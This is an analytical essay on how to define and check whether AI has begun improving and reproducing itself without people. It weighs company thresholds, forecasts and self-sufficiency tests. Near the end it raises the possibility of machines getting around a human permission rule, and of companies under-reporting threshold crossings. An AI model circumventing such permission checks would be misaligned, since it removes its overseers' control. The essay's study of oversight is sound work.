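Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency directly brings 0.4% more discoveries and raises AI capability by 0.5%. If each 1% rise in capability brings another 0.8% of discoveries, the total increase in discoveries is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8%. Discoveries then grow more slowly than efficiency, so efficiency growth slows. If each 1% rise in capability brought 1.4% more discoveries, the total would be 1.1% and growth would speed up. These values are invented, but studies of industries from farming to semiconductors put the direct effect well below 1%. Any lasting acceleration would therefore have to come from AI's help with research.

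The condition holds everything else constant, including the number of researchers and chips. AI companies have been adding both, so rapid progress doesn't show that the condition has been met. AI could also be making research much faster without making it accelerate by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the condition is to being met, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They calculate that for the feedback to sustain itself, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents came into use, the gain has been about 9% per point, so on this estimate the feedback is currently too weak. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of 2.4 and 15% to a factor of 4.

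Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and both numbers are uncertain. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. Developers tend to overestimate this speedup, so the true gap may be wider. But the researchers also see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

The feedback could also weaken as AI improves. People will become the bottleneck in research if AI still lacks good research judgement, as will chips if they are scarce and experiments need them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the second possibility. If AI researchers and computing are complements, adding millions of AI researchers does little good without more computing for their experiments.

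Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow abilities from broad ones. AI might become extremely good at making training code more efficient without becoming much better at economically useful work. A software lineage could then improve very quickly while robots barely changed, so we could infer little from its rapid improvement about how soon machines could replicate.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one industry helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, automating all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere brings the model's economy to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within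 six years.

This doesn't contradict the finding, from another paper Basil Halperin worked on, that today's feedback is too weak, because the six years start from full automation of software research, whereas the 9% describes research that people still direct. Anthropic's ratings for August 2026 classed none of its research as fully autonomous. Davidson and colleagues also conclude that bottlenecks would not prevent the explosion if automation spread quickly enough, so their result, like the forecasts for physical production, depends on the uncertain pace of automation.

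AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside each laboratory, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how research spending is divided among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems.

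## Setting the thresholds and judging a claim of arrival

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he thought they might be able to "in the near future". OpenAI has also denied that fully autonomous self-improvement is happening today, in a post quoted by Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Few organisations are better placed to know, but the two companies use different tests for how far AI has taken over its own development, and neither would settle whether machine evolution has begun.

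### What a usable threshold has to name

If a company announces that its AI now improves itself, nobody can check the claim, because it could mean anything from faster coding to a model that has trained its own replacement. The claim would be specific enough to check if the company said that between January and June model A trained model B, model B trained model C, no person sent A or B a message, and outside auditors read the complete logs.

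The second announcement names a unit (the lineage of models), a measure (messages from people), a duration (two generations in six months) and an independent checker. The unit matters because, without one, a company asked about its whole factory can answer with a fact about one robot.

A threshold should directly measure what it is meant to detect. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives the example of an AI that passes the bar exam by memorising a huge library of training material, but lacks the other abilities a lawyer needs in practice. Counting lines of code written by AI is a similarly indirect measure of whether AI is designing its successor.

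The observation period has to be long enough for agents to run out of goals that people left them, because they can work on such goals for a week.

The checker needs access to the evidence and the freedom to publish enough of it. METR had access at Anthropic but was not fully free to publish. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that voluntary safety frameworks may eventually have to become mandatory standards involving outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

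### The thresholds that companies have published

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. This level assumes that human researchers are still involved. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development.

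A model reaches Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it brings about a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example of such an improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would then take about four weeks.

OpenAI's threshold is the only published one discussed here that counts in generations, but it defines a generation as an improvement of a certain size, not as a round in which machines produce their successors. If AI tools made OpenAI's staff five times as fast, the company could meet the speed condition while people still chose every goal. An AI that did all the research alone, but only at the pace of 2024, would not meet it.

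*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold comes too late to serve as a warning. If "several months" means six, a company working at five times its old speed would make 30 months of progress before anyone had to act. The post also objects that OpenAI gives no working definition of a generational improvement and judges for itself whether a model has reached the threshold. In the system card for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator.

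The lateness is a serious fault in an alarm but not in a test of arrival, because such a test should be strict. The missing definition is a fault in both.

The post proposes that development should halt when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, as evaluated by an independent body. The horizon is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, which would have to double nearly five times to reach the threshold. This threshold is much clearer than OpenAI's, but it is still a stand-in, since a system that fails half of its two-month tasks needs somebody or something to identify the failures.

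OpenAI may soon replace its own wording. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all leading developers should prove their safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, it suggested perplexity as the nearest thing to an IQ score for a model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. The score could help compare finished models, but it can't be used to tell who made them.

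In its 2024 policy, Anthropic asked whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In its August and September 2026 reports, it asked instead whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of research, and answered no. A doubling is a lower threshold than OpenAI's fivefold increase, and Anthropic counts only the speedup due to AI. Isolating AI's contribution makes the test fairer but harder to apply, because nobody can observe the same company working without AI. The test also measures speed, so Anthropic could pass it and still need people.

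Two other candidates concern what an AI can do alone. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI has set a date for this product but not yet a test. Unless it publishes one beforehand, it will probably judge its own success, as it did with its research intern.

The other comes from *Automating AI Research* by Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic. It describes a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, that can train its own successor with no human involvement. *When AI builds itself* gives Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, which is almost the same. Clark's definition comes much closer to machine evolution because it requires that people not be involved, instead of timing their work. But it only describes an ability, so a laboratory could have such a model and never let it train a successor.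 The definition also doesn't require the successor to have the same ability.

Epoch AI published a series of robotics questions with the forecasting site Metaculus, alongside Denain and Rivière's study of robot production. One of them, *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, concerns robots that can do this on their own. It is a good test of dexterity, and forecasters list small, precise operations on several components at once as the main reason for delay. But if the robots may use finished chips, drives and a case, success would show only that they can assemble supplied parts, as the Cornell cubes did in 2005.

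### What would happen if people left

A more direct test is to take the people away. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, shows how to turn this into a measurement in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She asks how much output a sector would lose:

loss = 1 − (output without people ÷ output with people)

Tractors and combine harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can produce, but if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would stand still and farming would lose 100% of its output. Cotra thinks the same is true of every major sector of the economy.

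Cotra calls the point at which the loss from removing the people first drops below 100% adequacy. Machines can then make some progress alone. At parity, removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would. At supremacy, removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner only holds a computer back. Her definition of full automation of AI research lies somewhat beyond parity. It is met when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%.

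A hypothetical laboratory makes 100 units of progress a month. Its people could make 60 without AI, and its AI could make 5 without people. Losing the people would cut output by 95% and losing the AI would cut it by 40%, so the laboratory has reached adequacy but not parity. If the AI could make 70 alone, losing the people would cut output by 30%, which is past parity but not yet full automation. At 80, the laboratory would meet Cotra's definition of full automation. The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive.

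Of Cotra's levels, adequacy is the one that determines whether machine evolution has arrived. A lineage that keeps designing its successors indefinitely no longer needs people for that work, even if it does so at a twentieth of the old speed. Cotra's other levels mark when machines become economically dominant, which may be years later.

Cotra doubts that AI research has reached adequacy. She expects that if agents replaced all the human researchers, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she would not be completely shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy. She points out that nobody would notice, because no company would hand its research to machines that could barely do it. Ordinary business records therefore can't show when adequacy arrived, and somebody would have to run a deliberate trial to find out.

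A laboratory could run such a trial without dismissing any staff. It would give a group of agents a small model and a fixed amount of computing power, then send them no messages for as long as a generation normally takes. A team of people with AI tools and the same amount of computing power would serve as the comparison. The agents would pass if they produced a better model that could then take over their work. Clark expects a model to train its successor from start to finish, at least below the frontier, within a year or two of May 2026.

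Existing tests cover only parts of this. In PostTrainBench, which Clark describes, an agent receives a small open model and tries to raise its score on a given test by training it further. By April 2026 the best agents had reached average scores of 25% to 28%, while the developers' own tuned versions of the same models scored 51%. The agents did only the last stage of training, and people had chosen both the model and the target.

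A trial has to remove everyone at once. If two engineers can each repair a certain fault, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both stops the work. A company that sent its departments home one at a time could find that it could manage without each one and wrongly conclude that it could manage without all of them at once.

### How many people the machines still need

Cotra has also applied the test to the whole machine economy. In another Planned Obsolescence post, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain the power supply, mine quartz pure enough for chips, and find substitutes when a material ran short.

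This is the closest published threshold to machine evolution, but it differs in that Cotra leaves out improvement to keep the definition minimal. A population that only made identical copies would be self-sufficient without evolving, although she expects a real one to train much better successors quickly. In practice, a population would also need new inventions to keep growing.

Nobody can run this experiment, but researchers could estimate how many people the machines would need. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to map the whole production chain, from mines to data centres, and track the number each year. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, accepts the guess but doubts that the number could fall to a few thousand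 while robots still need occasional help. If machines can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile that supplies an essential material, somebody still has to be there to do the other 1%.

The number of tasks that people still perform is a better measure than the percentage that machines perform, because 99% can look complete while some tasks remain. That number must still reach zero before a claim of arrival is justified.

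### Watching, controlling and contributing

An auditor who counts the people in a building can overestimate or underestimate how many the process needs. Thirty engineers may watch a plant that would run just as well without them, while another plant may look deserted but depend on one woman who comes in twice a year to realign its lenses.

People can also be necessary without being in charge. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI makes all the high-level decisions and people carry them out, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI can direct them. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do the physical work, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Such a society would fail the test of withdrawing people, even though they would have no control over its direction.

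Permission is a harder case. On 30 November Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future models. He recommends 60 to 90 days, according to the Straits Times. If each generation took only four weeks, as in OpenAI's example, a 14-day wait would lengthen it by half. The wait doesn't contribute to the next model's design, but it leaves a decision to people.

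Suppose machines did all the work of producing each new generation, but a person had to sign a form before it could start. By the definition used here, machine evolution would not have begun, because no later generation would appear without the signature. But the company could quickly change that by dropping the rule. An auditor should therefore report separately on whether machines do all the work and whether they need a person's permission. The auditor should also find out whether the machines could get around the rule, because if they could, new generations would not depend on the signature.

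### Thresholds in order

The published thresholds mostly stop at one successor or measure something else. A fuller sequence would be:

1. Machines produce one successor, and people do no necessary work in that round.
2. That successor produces a successor of its own in the same way.
3. The lineage does this with hardware as well, including the chips and the machines that make them.
4. The lineage continues for several generations after people stop contributing.

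A second generation of successors is much better evidence of machine evolution than a first. A mare and a donkey can produce a healthy mule, but mules are almost always sterile, which you couldn't tell by looking at the parents. The first model to train a successor alone would start with goals, data and tools that people had prepared. Its successor might do better on every exam and still lack some ability that the parent had used to create it. The parent might also have used up the last of the ideas that people left behind. Von Neumann's complexity threshold concerns the same difference, between machines whose products can keep producing successors and machines whose products decline.

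The difference also has a simple mathematical form. Let *p* be the chance that each successor can produce the next one without help. The average number of further generations before the lineage fails is

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

That is 1 generation if *p* is 0.5, 9 if it is 0.9 and 99 if it is 0.99. A single success is compatible with all three values, but each further success makes the lower ones less likely.

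Hardware comes third because a software lineage could produce a grandchild on rented chips long before robots could run a chip factory. The order might differ for other machines. Moore's artificial plants were never built, but they would have made all their own hardware without designing anything new.

Continuation needs a minimum length in years as well as in generations. A lineage with enough spare chips for five years and a new generation every six months could go through ten generations without making a chip. A reasonable rule is that the lineage must outlast its stock of every part it did not make itself.

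Small errors also add up over many generations. Clark calculates that if a method for keeping AI aligned with its makers' intentions is 99.9% accurate, its accuracy would fall to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. He assumes that nothing corrects the errors, so the figures are not a forecast. The same arithmetic applies to any ability that a lineage passes on imperfectly, including the ability to make successors. To meet the last threshold, machines must be able to find and repair inherited faults.

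### Three cases in one table

The table applies the six checks to UBTech's humanoid factory, Anthropic's line of Claude models and the mother robot from ETH Zurich and Cambridge.

| Case | Supplied from outside | Who builds | Who designs | What is inherited | Who selects | Speed of generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid factory | Components, power, the factory's own equipment | People and fixed machines; humanoids carry parts | UBTech's engineers | Drawings and programs that the company keeps | The company and its customers | None yet, since the robots equip no new factories |
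| Model lineage | Chips, power, data, goals | Training software, on hardware that people supply | AI writes most of the code; people set the aims | Code, data, methods, sometimes weights | People, with the help of automatic scores | Months, with people in every round |
| Mother robot | Cubes, glue, power, the arm itself | The arm | Software, by random changes within human rules | The walkers' genomes | Software, by a human standard | Ten rounds of walkers in each experiment, none of arms |

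The checks don't add up to a score, because one missing function is enough to stop a lineage. Counting the table cells in which machines do the work would rank the mother robot first, although no arm ever made another arm.

None of the three has reached even the first threshold, though the model lineage is probably closest. Complete logs showing that one model generation was produced without a human decision would change that verdict, but better coding scores would not. For the factory, the equivalent would be a second plant that the robots from the first had equipped and started. For the mother robot, it would be an arm that could build a working arm.

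### What forecasters are actually forecasting

Hardly anyone has put a date on machine evolution itself. The available forecasts cover narrower or neighbouring events.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | A frontier model can train its successor with no human involvement | 30% by the end of 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence | AI research can make some progress without people | Within a couple of years |
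| Cotra, in Cotra and Lee | Machines could sustain and copy themselves if everyone died | More likely than not within 10 years |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | The same | Under 10% within 20 years; median 50 years |
| Metaculus, 19 forecasters | Robots on sale can build a personal computer on their own | August 2030 |

Clark's forecast is based on the view that AI advances mostly through methodical engineering. Researchers enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. Machines have become very good at most of those steps. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of a published paper from its code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

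He gives only a 30% chance for 2027 because AI has not yet shown the unconventional ideas that he thinks research sometimes requires. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he will take that as a sign of a fundamental deficiency in the current technology. This deadline is unusually helpful because it tells readers when to count the evidence against his forecast. He also co-founded a company that is trying to bring the event about, although he bases his case on public data.

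Lee's doubts concern the physical world. When he wrote an article about Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, they seemed ready to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere. He thinks repair is the main obstacle for humanoids. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying, however clever it is. Once a prototype has all the relevant human abilities, he expects that producing 100 million to a billion affordable, reliable copies will take another 10 to 20 years. He puts the chance that machines never become self-sufficient at 10% or 20%.

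He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra answers that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, because chip production already limits them. A sufficiently capable AI could also do a new job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She suspects that poor control software limits robots more than poor bodies do. She also doesn't rule out that superintelligent AI would skip humanoid robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

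Her reply is persuasive for any task that somebody has a reason to automate. It is weaker for thousands of minor tasks further up the supply chain, where a few people do the work cheaply and no one would earn much by replacing them. General-purpose robots would solve this, as she says, but she and Lee disagree about whether they will be good and durable enough within ten years. They agree that the things to watch are how many humanoids companies produce and how good, how expensive and how easy to repair the robots' hands are.

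Clark and Lee could both be right, because their forecasts are about different thresholds. A model might train its successor in 2028 on chips that people made, in a data centre that people maintain, while full self-sufficiency remained decades away.

Forecasts of robot numbers bear even less directly on machine evolution. Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Because they assume that people run the factories, either outcome could happen without any progress towards machine evolution.

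### False alarms

Company figures are the most common source of false alarms, as with UBTech's slogan and Anthropic's ratings of its own research. Even honest figures can mislead, so an outsider would have to repeat the measurement on a sample the company did not choose.

News reports can also leave out the baseline for a figure. METR compared Anthropic with itself a year earlier, but The Straits Times reports the finding as models "improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI". A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic has passed its own threshold of a doubling due to AI.

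Rapid growth is an equally unreliable sign of arrival, because human workers can produce it too. According to Denain and Rivière, American tank production multiplied by about 4.5 a year during the Second World War. At that rate output doubles in under six months, which is faster than most estimates for a fully automated economy.

A successful trial can also be a false alarm if the machines were using up supplies or following plans that people had provided, or if the company reports only one run out of fifty. Publishing the number of planned runs in advance would address the selective reporting.

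### Missed arrivals

The opposite mistake, failing to report that a model has passed a threshold, could be harder to correct, and a company might have reasons to make it. At OpenAI's Critical level, the company would have to apply safeguards during development, and Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Companies can therefore report a threshold too readily or not readily enough, depending on whether investors or safety rules matter more to them at the time.

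People may also stay in their jobs after the process has stopped needing them. Reviewers who approve everything, or operators who never touch the controls, make a lineage look more dependent on people than it is. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, and people still do a few tasks, and nobody can tell how hard those people would be to replace.

The change during that period could be gradual. If the hours of human work behind each generation halved every year, they would fall by a factor of about a thousand in ten years, without an unusual drop in any single year. At some point the remaining work would stop being necessary and people would continue it only out of habit, but output and employment data would not reveal when.

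A claim of arrival should give two dates, that of the last trial in which the lineage stopped after people withdrew, and that of the first in which it continued without them long enough to pass. Without regular trials, those dates could be many years apart.
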